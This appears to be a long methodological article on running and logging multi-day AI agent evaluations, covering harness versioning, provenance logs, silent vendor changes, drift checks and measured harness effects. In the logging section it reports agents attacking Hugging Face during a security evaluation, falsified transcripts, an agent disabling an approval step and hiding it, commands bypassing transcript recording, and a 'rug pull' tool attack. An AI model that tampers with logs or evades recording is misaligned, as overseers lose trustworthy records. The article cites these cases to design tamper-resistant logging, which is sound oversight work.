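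Approved changes are usually better made in batches. Making twelve changes at twelve different times divides a 14-day run into 13 segments averaging about 26 hours. Making them in two batches gives three segments averaging 112 hours, which leaves more time to observe the agent between changes. Batching also gives people time to drop fixes that turn out to be unnecessary.

The drawback of batching changes is that nobody can tell which one made the difference. Changing one variable at a time, as leehanchung advises, is right for experiments on the harness, which belong in separate forks. The main run is rarely long enough to learn much about each change anyway.

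### Version numbers and hashes

Evaluators need names for the configurations that a plan allows. Software developers often use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The first number goes up for a major change, the second for a minor one and the third for a patch. Terminal-Bench applies this to tasks, and the size of the change determines what happens to old results:

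| Change to the task | Example | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A correction that doesn't meaningfully affect scores | Reuse them |
| Minor | A new scorer, running in a separate container from the agent | Regrade the saved work |
| Major | A significant change to the agent's environment | Run the agent again |

The largest change to any task determines the benchmark's new version. Suppose 90 of a benchmark's 100 tasks stay the same, five get a patch, three get a minor change and two get a major one. The benchmark gets a new major version, but the evaluators only have to rerun the two tasks with major changes and regrade the three with minor changes, and they can keep the other 95 results.

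Terminal-Bench justifies this system by arguing that agent tasks have become too complicated to get right the first time. The median task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, and many faults become apparent only when new agents attempt it. Forbidding all changes to tasks would keep results comparable but leave the faults in place.

Regrading works only if the evaluators saved the agent's output and the agent never had access to the scorer. An agent that can run the scoring tests will adapt its work to them, so changing the tests changes the agent's environment and counts as a major change.

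The same scheme can cover harnesses, but fewer old results will remain usable after a change. Evaluators can grade a finished program again under new rules, but they can't work out from the old record what the agent would have done with a different memory limit. So most material changes to a harness are major. A vendor's version numbers won't necessarily reflect this, because vendors choose them for their users. A small release that shortens command outputs may barely matter to a programmer but still alter a ten-day run.

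A version number is only a label. Many systems let people attach a tag such as "latest" or "stable" to one version of a program and later move it to another. Even a tag like "v1.2" can be moved if its owner allows it. A log could therefore show "latest" on both day 1 and day 8 even though the program had changed in between.

A content hash avoids this problem. It is a short string that a program calculates from the content, so changing a single character produces a different string. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share a hash, so if the hashes on day 1 and day 8 match, the files match too.

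The evaluators need the version number to tell how large a change was, because fixing a typo alters a hash as thoroughly as adding a browser does. They also have to keep the files, because nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash. They can't hash a model that runs on a vendor's servers, so they depend on the vendor's identifier and on the vendor not changing which model it refers to.

### What clinical trials do

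Medical researchers have dealt with changes to long, expensive experiments for decades. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that the protocol of a randomized trial should cover. These include the protocol's date and version identifier, when doctors may modify a patient's treatment, who will see interim results, who can stop the trial, and how the researchers will communicate amendments. An evaluator could copy most of this into a change plan.

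Reports of finished trials follow a companion checklist called CONSORT. According to the EQUATOR Network's *10. Changes to trial protocol*, researchers should report every important change, when they made it and why, and distinguish planned changes from unplanned ones. In one example, researchers testing online support for people with eczema raised their target from 200 to 303 participants in each of two trials because new evidence from outside the trials suggested that a smaller improvement would matter to patients. Changing the target for that reason is much less worrying than changing it after seeing which treatment is ahead.

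People can depart from a protocol without reporting it. The EQUATOR Network cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. A second study found differences in 40% of 48 trials. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes. Evaluation teams are likely to depart from a change plan without reporting it too, unless someone compares the plan with the final report.

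The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of drug regulators and companies, covers trials with planned changes, such as dropping one of two doses after an interim analysis. It doesn't cover unplanned amendments. Researchers must describe the expected rule for making changes before the trial starts and keep the number of changes small. People outside the company who have no other role in the trial should review any results that identify the treatment groups. For limits on false positives, the draft refers to an older guideline, ICH E9, and the usual approach of fixing the acceptable error rate in advance. The false-positive rate can more than double if researchers adjust a trial's size according to the apparent effect and then analyze the results as though they hadn't.

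CONSERVE, a set of reporting guidelines from 2021, covers changes forced on researchers by what it calls extenuating circumstances. *Research interrupted*, about a rehabilitation trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, quotes its definition of these as unavoidable situations, usually outside the investigators' control, that lead to modifications. A vendor withdrawing a model on day six would fit this definition, but an automatic update that the evaluators could have switched off would not. *CONSERVE Checklists* (2026) include items on who planned, reviewed and approved the modifications, and whether data from the trial influenced them.

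Agent runs differ from medical trials in several ways that limit the comparison. A trial has many patients and usually a control group, so statisticians can estimate how often a design would give a wrong answer and correct for its adaptations. A single long agent run has neither. Medical adaptations also tend to change the number of patients or the choice of treatment groups, whereas adding a new tool mid-run is more like reformulating a drug while the only patient is taking it. But evaluators can wipe an agent's memory and start over, which no doctor can do with a patient, so apart from the cost of a rerun, they have less excuse for continuing a compromised run.

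The closest medical parallel may be a trial protocol that specifies when a patient's dose goes up or down, which makes the dosing rule part of the treatment under test. In the same way, a rule such as "add a browser after 48 hours without progress" can be part of the system that an evaluation tests. Other evaluators can then apply the same rule to a different model, even if that model gets stuck at a different point or never needs the browser. They can't do this with Zhang's first run, because he didn't write down a rule for when to help and what to build.

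### Does a frozen harness measure the wrong agent?

People who deploy agents keep improving their harnesses. A business that noticed its shop agent guessing at prices would fix the problem the same day, so a test that leaves the problem unfixed for two weeks may seem artificial.

A model can behave very differently in a test setup than in a real product. Gertler and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation of whether models attack computer systems outside their assigned task. With a production harness and system prompt, the measured tendency could fall more than 100-fold compared with OpenAI's research setup. This is a preliminary result from one evaluation, but a reader who applied the research figure to the product would be badly misled.

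That is a reason to choose the harness carefully, and evaluators can freeze a production harness as easily as a research one. If the agent normally writes its own tools, they can let it continue and freeze the rules about what it may edit. If the product includes an engineer who fixes problems daily, they can test the agent and engineer together, with written limits on what the engineer may do and a record of the hours the engineer works. The result then describes a maintained service, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the model.

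The objection is stronger when the question is whether a model could do something dangerous with the best available support. An attacker would keep improving the harness, so a frozen run could easily underestimate the risk. A development run with skilled people making changes is better evidence here, though it can't show how much of the success came from the model.

Results from a frozen harness also go out of date. At the pace of the Claude Code releases described earlier, a harness frozen for a two-week run would be several versions old by the end. Rerunning a few short tasks on the new version can reveal obvious differences, but it won't catch a fault that takes days to appear.

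## What to log, and how to make the log reliable

A change plan covers what people may do to the harness during a run. To interpret the score, readers also need to know what people actually did and what changed without their involvement. Evaluators can record this in a provenance log. A good log lets someone who had no part in the evaluation reconstruct the agent's setup at any moment in the run.

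### The five records

Gertler and colleagues recommend five records for a harness that can change:

1. What ships: the exact version of the harness, the model or models it runs with, and the settings of its eight components.
2. What may change: the parts that people or the agent may alter, the parts they may not, and how the harness enforces this.
3. The configuration at the start of the run, as a copy or a hash.
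4. Each material change during the run.
5. The state at the end: the final configuration, the outcome, and the files that the evaluators kept.

The change plan already records much of what may change. The log also needs the starting configuration, even if nobody alters the harness, because two teams can install the same version and still begin with different configurations. One team may have picked another model or have a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically.

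Evaluators can also use these records to look for missing entries. If an agent starts with 12 tools, and the log has entries for two additions and one removal, the agent should end with 13. If it ends with 14, at least one change is missing from the log. But this check won't reveal a tool that someone added on day five and removed on day six without logging either change, so evaluators also need to compare the log with the real configuration at regular intervals.

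Current products don't necessarily keep such records. Gertler and colleagues concluded from Claude Code's documentation that it did not produce the start, change or end record by itself. People could reconstruct some changes from its session logs and permission events, but would have to add who requested and authorized each one.

### A complete entry for one change

Gertler and colleagues want the log to include, for every material change, the old and new values, who or what requested the change, its authorization, the period it was in force, and any reversal. Suppose an agent in a two-week development run is moving a large program to a new database. It has been running all of the program's tests after every small edit, which takes about 40 minutes each time.

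| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 17 |
| Component | Operational knowledge (system prompt) |
| Old value | Prompt version 3, hash beginning 8c1f, copy in the archive |
| New value | Prompt version 4, hash beginning e07b, copy in the archive. One added line: "After each edit, run only the tests for the files you changed." |
| Reason | The agent spent 31 of the last 48 hours waiting for tests |
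| Requester | D. Okafor, operator on duty |
| Authorization | M. Lindqvist, who had not seen the score, approved it on day 4 at 13:42 UTC under rule 3 of the change plan |
| Time in force | From model call 2,640 (day 4, 14:07:32 UTC) through model call 5,870 (day 6, 09:15:10 UTC) |
| Reversal | Entry 23 restored version 3, because the agent had missed a failure in a file it had not edited. The agent's notes still contain the shorter testing rule. |

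The entry number, component and reason are additions to Gertler and colleagues' list. The reason lets a reader classify the change. Here the harness was working as designed and the operator wanted the agent to use its time better, so the change was not a repair.

A new prompt is in force from the first model call that uses it, which may be well after the operator saved the file. Some harnesses load the prompt only when a session starts, so if the current session lasts another six hours, the agent will keep using the old prompt for that long.

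Gertler and colleagues also want this record to be append-only, so people can add entries but can't edit or delete them. If entry 17 needs an end time on day six, the operator records it in a new entry, 23, which refers to entry 17. The log viewer displays the two together, as in the table.

Restoring the old prompt doesn't stop the agent from following the shorter testing rule in its notes. This is carryover, an effect of an earlier configuration that persists after a change. Noting it in the log entry helps whoever analyzes the run know where to start.

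Changes made by the agent fit the same format. If the agent writes a script to check its messages, the log entry names the agent as the requester, identified by the model call number, and gives the rule that allows it to create scripts as the authorization. An agent can make hundreds of such changes a day, so the logging software has to write these entries automatically.

### Enough detail to rebuild any moment

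The five records don't include every model output and tool call. Evaluators of long runs should keep those as well, because the effective configuration at a given time doesn't show what was in the model's context.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, presents a working example called TRACE, a free software package for experiments on agents. It uses Pi, a small open-source harness, and gives each run its own process and a fresh temporary folder. An add-on that the agent can't see then logs:

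- the system prompt, and the complete context before each model call
- the request in the exact form in which the harness sends it to the model's provider
- every tool definition and tool call
- each memory, from its selection to its insertion in the context, and any later modification
- changes to files in the agent's folder
- the model identifier that the researcher requested and the one that the provider reported

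The bug that made Claude Code lose its older reasoning shows why it is useful to log both the context and the request. Claude Code's requests included an instruction for Anthropic's servers to discard all but the latest block of reasoning. A copy of the conversation on the user's machine could therefore have looked complete while the model was working with less.

Tool definitions belong in the log because models respond to their wording. Hagar cites experiments in which a longer or more positive description made models choose a tool more often. A changed definition can also be an attack. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which someone alters a tool after the user has vetted it and the user still trusts it. Logging a hash of every definition at each call would show when a definition changed.

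Memory edits need the same care, and an entry that reads "memory updated" is useless without the old and new text. Hagar used TRACE to ask six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results each time and different one-sentence memories about the user. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often than with no memory. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect. These results come from 3,000 trials, so they are good evidence that one sentence in memory can change what a model cites.

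Hagar's trials were much simpler than a run of several days. Each was a new session with one question, the agent couldn't modify the memory, and compaction was off. The researcher also set every condition in advance, so there was no need to record who requested or approved a change. An evaluator using TRACE's approach for a long run should add fields for the requester and the approver.

If the agent works in a container (a packaged copy of the programs and system files it needs), the log should include the container's hash. The hash covers only the container's initial contents, so evaluators also have to log any software the agent installs later.

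Four timestamps per step are enough for most purposes: when the harness sent the request, when the reply arrived, when the tool started, and when it finished. Together with each reply's token count, they would help explain why Gemini took 45% longer per action in its second Pokémon run. Replies with more tokens would suggest longer reasoning, while the same number of tokens arriving more slowly would suggest slower servers. Each event should also have a sequence number, because computers sometimes correct their clocks during a run, which can put timestamps out of order.

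Logging all of this takes a lot of space if the software saves repeated text every time it appears. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and the harness sends the whole conversation every time. The requests contain about 500 million tokens, but only a million of them are new. Saving each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids nearly all of the repetition. The log will also contain private material, such as passwords that the agent typed, so evaluators should decide in advance who may read it and what to remove from public copies.

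### What existing log formats leave out

Inspect is a free evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that an Inspect log contains the task, the model, the settings and every attempt, and that a user can export the configuration from the log to start the same evaluation again. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and replies for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. This is enough to check that the setup works at the start, but an evaluator who wants to reconstruct what happened days later in the run must switch on logging for all calls. On ordinary agent benchmarks, Inspect's logs are now about a tenth of their former size because it stores repeated messages once and compresses the files better, and the savings are larger on longer tasks.

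Inspect also has something close to a change entry for edits made after the run. If a researcher corrects a score, the log keeps the original and can store the correction's author and reason. If an operator edits a prompt on day four of a run, the new text will appear in the logged messages, but the requester and the authorization must be recorded in a separate entry.

The logging software can change too. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 Inspect releases between October 6 and October 31. One fixed a fault that let the logged inputs and outputs change when an agent later edited a message, so an older log could show the edited message instead of what the model originally received. Releases that month also began keeping each reply's headers and the provider's identifier for each request, even when Inspect doesn't save the raw call. Evaluators should log the version of their logging software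 for the same reason they log the harness version.

OpenTelemetry is a more general standard for monitoring software, and some companies use it for agents. Its conventions for AI calls have separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. In the 2025 versions, saving prompts was optional, and no standard field recorded who had requested or approved a configuration change. Evaluators can define their own events with fields for this information, but other teams' software won't be able to interpret them.

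### Silent changes in products and models

Operators can log their own edits. Silent changes are harder to log because the evaluators may not know that anything changed.

Anthropic's review of Claude Code's problems in early 2026 covers two deliberate changes as well as the reasoning bug. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It explained the change in a notice inside the product, then reversed it on April 7 after complaints. On April 16, after weeks of internal testing had found no harm, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the line on April 20.

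Imagine that an evaluator had started a two-week run with Claude Opus 4.6 on April 5, using the default settings and automatic updates. If each change reached their machine on the day Anthropic made it, the run would have gone through four configurations:

| Dates | Reasoning effort | Bug that discards reasoning after an idle hour | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 5–6 | Medium | Present | No |
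| April 7–9 | High | Present | No |
| April 10–15 | High | Fixed | No |
| April 16–18 | High | Fixed | Yes |

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems in its own evaluations. It missed the bug partly because of an unrelated experiment that existed only inside the company, and partly because a display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. If Anthropic had this much trouble, an outside evaluator watching one agent would probably have noticed nothing. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs call the model, so an evaluator who called the same models from their own pinned harness would have avoided all of them.

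A vendor may also silently replace the model behind an API model name, which is why TRACE logs both the requested and the reported identifier. Some services also pass a request to a different model when the first one refuses or is unavailable. In October 2026, UK AISI corrected Inspect's cost tracking, which had been charging such requests at the wrong model's price. Logging the reported model at every call reveals such a switch, but only if the vendor reports it.

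TRACE can also run its conditions in random order, so that a model change halfway through an experiment affects them all about equally. This works well for thousands of short trials but doesn't help with a single long run, where everything after the change comes from the new model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that some of the agent tools used on Terminal-Bench set or vary the model's reasoning effort in ways that evaluators can't inspect or correct. The number of reasoning tokens, where the vendor provides it, roughly indicates when this happens.

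### Websites and machines

An agent that works on the live web can also face a different task from one day to the next. A shop may change its prices, or a news site may put an article behind a paywall. Tasks that don't involve browsing have a similar problem if they download software, which can change after the benchmark is released. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, though the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. These software changes were probably responsible for only part of the 12 points, because agent benchmarks can also have instructions that prescribe too much and scorers that specify too little.

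Hagar avoided the problem by giving the agent a search tool that always returned the same results and another tool that opened saved copies of the pages. This is the better choice when the evaluators can predict what the agent will need. They can't predict this for an agent that has to follow the news or run a real shop, but they can save a copy of every page it opens. The run still won't be repeatable, but a reader can see when the agent missed a price because the page had changed.

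The machine an agent runs on matters more than one might expect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks. Container software guarantees each container an amount of a resource such as memory, and kills the container if it reaches a set limit. In the strictest setting, the guarantee and the limit both equaled the benchmark's recommendation, so a momentary spike in memory could end an attempt. The loosest setting had no limit.

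| Limit | Attempts that failed because of infrastructure | Change in success rate from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | none |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. It barely affected the score because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the agents were solving tasks they couldn't solve before. In one task that required fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a large set of data science packages, which worked with plenty of memory but crashed the container when memory was low. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

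The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. The Terminal-Bench team has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with generous resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results.

If an agent's container crashes on day five of a long run and restarts on a larger machine, the agent may succeed at something it had failed at several times, and an observer could easily mistake this for learning. To prevent that mistake, the log should record the guaranteed amount, the limit and the agent's use of each resource, along with every time the container software killed a process. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this formally.

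### Pinning, and checking for drift

Pinning a component means fixing it to one exact version. Evaluators can turn off automatic updates, refer to containers by their hashes, list exact versions of software packages, and use a dated model identifier if the vendor offers one. Hagar pinned Pi to version 0.85.1. TRACE also turns off a Pi feature that loads instruction files and add-ons from the researcher's own computer, since these could otherwise enter the experiment unnoticed.

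A vendor can change a hosted model even when evaluators have pinned everything they can. To check for this, they can run a small, fixed set of tasks before the long run and repeat it at intervals. If the pass rate drops sharply, something has probably changed.

Small sets can detect only large changes. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $N$ the number of attempts in each check. The smallest difference between two checks that evaluators can reliably detect is roughly

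$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The factor of 2.8 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of catching a real change of size $\delta$. With a pass rate of 50% and a cost of $0.50 per attempt, the formula gives:

| Attempts per check | Example | Detectable change | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 tasks, 5 times each | 28 points | $25 |
| 200 | 20 tasks, 10 times each | 14 points | $100 |
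| 800 | 40 tasks, 20 times each | 7 points | $400 |
| 3,200 | 80 tasks, 40 times each | 3.5 points | $1,600 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many attempts. A check with 200 attempts would catch a fall from 50% to 36%, but it would miss a 3-point drop about nine times out of ten. Catching a drop that small would take about 4,400 attempts per check.

Results are noisiest at a 50% pass rate, so real checks can do somewhat better. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. Scores from one attempt per task had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. At best, comparing two such scores would reliably detect changes of about 6 points or more. Even a 500-task check could easily miss most of the effects in Anthropic's postmortem.

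Evaluators can detect smaller changes with the same number of attempts by comparing quantities that vary less than success does. Suppose the model uses an average of 4,000 reasoning tokens per attempt, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Comparing two checks of 200 attempts each would then reliably reveal a change of about 560 tokens, or 14%. Switching from high to medium effort might well change token use by that much. Such a change is a good reason to look more closely, though it doesn't show that the agent has become better or worse.

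Frequent checks produce false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 14 independent daily checks would give at least one false alarm about half the time. Evaluators should therefore repeat any check that raises an alarm before they pause a run.

The check should use the same harness build as the main run, on a separate machine so that it can't disturb the agent. Ideally, its tasks would exercise the parts of the harness most likely to matter later in the run. One task could be long enough to trigger compaction, and another could leave the agent idle for more than an hour. The idle task might have exposed the Claude Code bug within a day.

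### Protecting the log and testing it against other evidence

An agent with write access to its own log can ruin it by accident, for example by deleting old files to free up space. It could also change the log deliberately. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that turns off an approval requirement and leaves the change out of the record. They therefore want the log stored where the agent can't write.

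A separate program should receive each log entry as the event happens and save it on another machine. The harness may send new entries, but neither the harness nor the agent should have permission to alter old ones. To make tampering easier to detect, each entry can include a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 17, its hash will no longer match the one in entry 18. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the evaluators should also send the latest hash to someone outside the team every hour or so.

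These measures protect entries after they reach the log, but they can't ensure that the entries are true or complete. On October 28, 2026, UK AISI released a fix to stop agents' commands from bypassing Inspect's transcript recording. Any command that bypassed the recording would be missing from the log, however well the log was protected.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Investigators from the evaluation organization METR and the research group Redwood Research estimated that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

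Evaluators therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent or its harness. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording changes where they take effect and regularly comparing the log with independent observations of the configuration. For the database agent in the earlier example, this could work as follows:

1. When the run starts, the recording program logs its own version and the hashes of all the configuration files.
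2. Every hour, a program outside the container calculates the hashes of the files in use and compares them with the log.
3. A network gateway keeps its own list of the sites that the agent contacts.
4. Each day, someone matches the request identifiers in the log with the provider's usage records.
5. If the recording program stops, it logs the length of the gap when it restarts.

If the hashes match at 2:00 and differ at 3:00, the configuration changed in that hour. A change that someone reverses within the hour could go undetected, so the outside program should also run a comparison whenever a protected file changes. The provider's records might contain 5,912 requests when the log contains 5,870. The extra 42 may be automatic retries, and the evaluators can use the identifiers to check. The evaluators won't be able to observe some parts of the system, such as the model's weights on the vendor's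 servers, and the log should list those parts.

A random sample can show how complete the log is. METR sampled 100 messages between agents and searched the transcripts for the action behind each one. The investigators concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' messaging activity. Container resets caused part of the gap, which is another reason to copy entries out of the container immediately. In a smaller evaluation, if reviewers pick 100 events at random from the gateway's list and find all of them in the log, they can be about 95% confident that the log is missing less than 3% of such events.

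The investigators, who had six days on site in all, also lost time because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told them that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. During their second visit, they estimated the times themselves and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls. Their charts still carry a warning that the times may be slightly wrong. An error of a few minutes hardly matters on a chart that covers several days, but if an operator edits a prompt at 14:07 and the agent solves its problem at 14:09, it can reverse the apparent order of the two events.

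## How much the harness changes results when the model stays the same

If the log of a ten-day run shows that an operator replaced the agent's memory rules on day five, a reader needs a rough idea of how much such a change could affect the final score. A harness effect is the difference in results between two harnesses when the model and task stay the same. Several research teams have measured harness effects on shorter tasks, and the published figures range from less than 1 point to almost 60. The figures differ mainly because the studies used different models, put different amounts of pressure on the agents' memory, and varied in how carefully they connected the harnesses to the benchmarks.

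### Model, harness and interaction

The smallest useful experiment tests all four combinations of two models and two harnesses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Finding the Right Fit*. They gave agents 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with up to eight hours for each. Their harnesses included OpenHands, an open platform for models from many companies, and Pi, the small harness that Hagar also used.

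| | OpenHands | Pi | Change from OpenHands to Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | −27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | +11.1 |
| Claude's lead over GPT | +7.9 | −30.2 | −38.1 |

Moving from OpenHands to Pi lowered scores by 7.9 points on average, but neither model's change was close to that average. The interaction, which is how much the harness effect differs between models, is 38.1 points here. The ranking in the table also reverses, with Claude leading in one harness and trailing in the other. Interactions don't always reverse a ranking. If Pi had lowered Claude's score by 5 points and not changed GPT's, there would still be an interaction, but Claude would lead in both harnesses.

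Li and colleagues scored one run of each task, so chance could explain some of these differences. Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands, while GPT leads by 19 in Pi. The results are good evidence that the model and harness interact, but weak evidence that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

With more models and harnesses, researchers can split every score into parts. *MedicalHarness* writes the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on repetition $\sigma$ as

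$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\alpha_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the harness's average minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is what remains of the model-harness pair's average after subtracting $\mu$, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one repetition's score and that pair's average. Squaring each term except $\mu$ and averaging over all the runs gives four variances, which add up to the total variance if every pair has the same number of runs.

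In the Claude and GPT example, the model accounts for 31 squared points of variance, the harness for 16 and the interaction between them for 91. Without repeated runs, all three figures include random variation, so evaluators should run every combination at least twice. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends the two-by-two design as a minimum, with the tasks, computing environment, scoring, model settings and stopping rules held constant.

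That paper reports two further quantities. Harness variance is how much one model's scores vary across harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance is how much the scores in one harness vary across models, averaged over the harnesses. *MedicalHarness* includes a proof that both contain the interaction:

$$\overline{HV} = V_{\text{harness}} + V_{\text{interaction}}, \qquad \overline{MV} = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{interaction}}.$$

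If the first is larger, the average harness effect is larger than the average model effect. Their ratio doesn't show how much the interaction between harness and model contributed.

### Three similar models in three harnesses

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the strongest argument that harnesses matter more than models. Its central claim, which is limited to long tasks and leading models of similar ability, is that scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model.

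The researchers tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of every combination and a limit of 50 steps per task. They built three harnesses:

- The minimal harness kept the whole history in view, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls.
- The improved harness summarized older steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried after certain errors.
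- The full harness added checks on the agent's work, detection of repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

Harness variance was 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the model variance of 2.37. Comparing every pair of models across every pair of harnesses gave nine comparisons, and the models' ranking reversed in six of them.

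In the run logs, agents using the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier evidence or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work. These differences may explain why the better harnesses helped.

### How much of the 7.8 would survive other choices

The researchers chose these three models because their scores were close: 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on a public coding leaderboard in April 2026. This fits the paper's claim about comparable models, but it guarantees that the variance between models will be small unless the leaderboard is badly wrong.

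If GPT-5.4 were replaced with a model that scored 20 points lower in every harness, harness variance would stay at 18.48, but model variance would rise from 2.37 to about 79. The ratio of harness variance to model variance would fall from 7.8 to 0.23, even though the harnesses had not changed.

*MedicalHarness* has a real example of this problem. On its memory tasks, harness variance was 1.45 times model variance across three of the models, but 0.64 times model variance across all five.

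The harness variance also depends on which harnesses are compared. The minimal harness was deliberately bare, and a slightly better one would have reduced the variance. The paper acknowledges that defining a representative set of harnesses is an open problem.

The scores are also uncertain because 100 tasks is a small sample. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, for one run with a 58% pass rate is

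$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

Averaging two runs on the same tasks lowers the standard error somewhat, to 3.5 points at best. Gaps between models are a little more certain than this suggests because all the models faced the same easy and hard tasks. If two models have different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is still 3.2 to 4.5 points.

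Eight of the nine gaps between models are 3 points or smaller, and the largest is 5. We therefore can't tell from this experiment which model is better in any given harness. The gain from the minimal to the full harness averages 10 points and appears in all three models, so it is probably real.

The ranking reversals are much weaker evidence than they look. If the three models were equally good and chance alone decided their order in each harness, we would expect 4.5 reversals in nine comparisons. Six is the maximum, because two models that change places at all must do so in exactly two of the three harness comparisons. Chance would produce six reversals about 47% of the time.

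In each of the nine combinations, the two runs differed by no more than one task out of 100, although reruns on SWE-bench Verified usually vary more. If a rerun changed the outcome of six tasks on average, all nine pairs would be this close in about one in a thousand experiments. The researchers used the models' default settings, so it's unclear why the runs agreed so well, and I would not use the agreement to argue that run-to-run noise is negligible.

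### Studies that found small effects

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, split into the 45 hardest and a larger set of 445 that they could score.

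On the 45 hard tasks, an ordinary rerun switched a median of 13% of outcomes between pass and fail, measured over many pairs of runs. Changing the harness also switched a median of 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. No harness consistently scored highest.

Four of the models also attempted the larger set, which gave 12 pairwise comparisons of harnesses. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. Cost varied more. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

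A single run could easily have given a different impression of how much the harness matters. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han did find some large effects, and a harness that did badly with one model could do well with another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently partly because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

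*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, with one counted attempt per task and 50 minutes for each. The task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These results seem at first to contradict the ratio of 7.8.

The percentages use a different yardstick, however. Dan and colleagues split the variance of single pass-or-fail outcomes, most of which comes from the tasks and from chance. The ratio of 7.8 comes from averages over 100 tasks, where much of that variation has canceled out. Using the published scores, we can convert both experiments to both measures:

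| Source of variance | 100-task experiment, average scores | 100-task experiment, single outcomes | *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, average scores | *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, single outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 16.7 | 0.7% | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| Model | 0.6 | 0.02% | 14.7 | 2.7% |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 0.07% | 2.1 | 0.4% |

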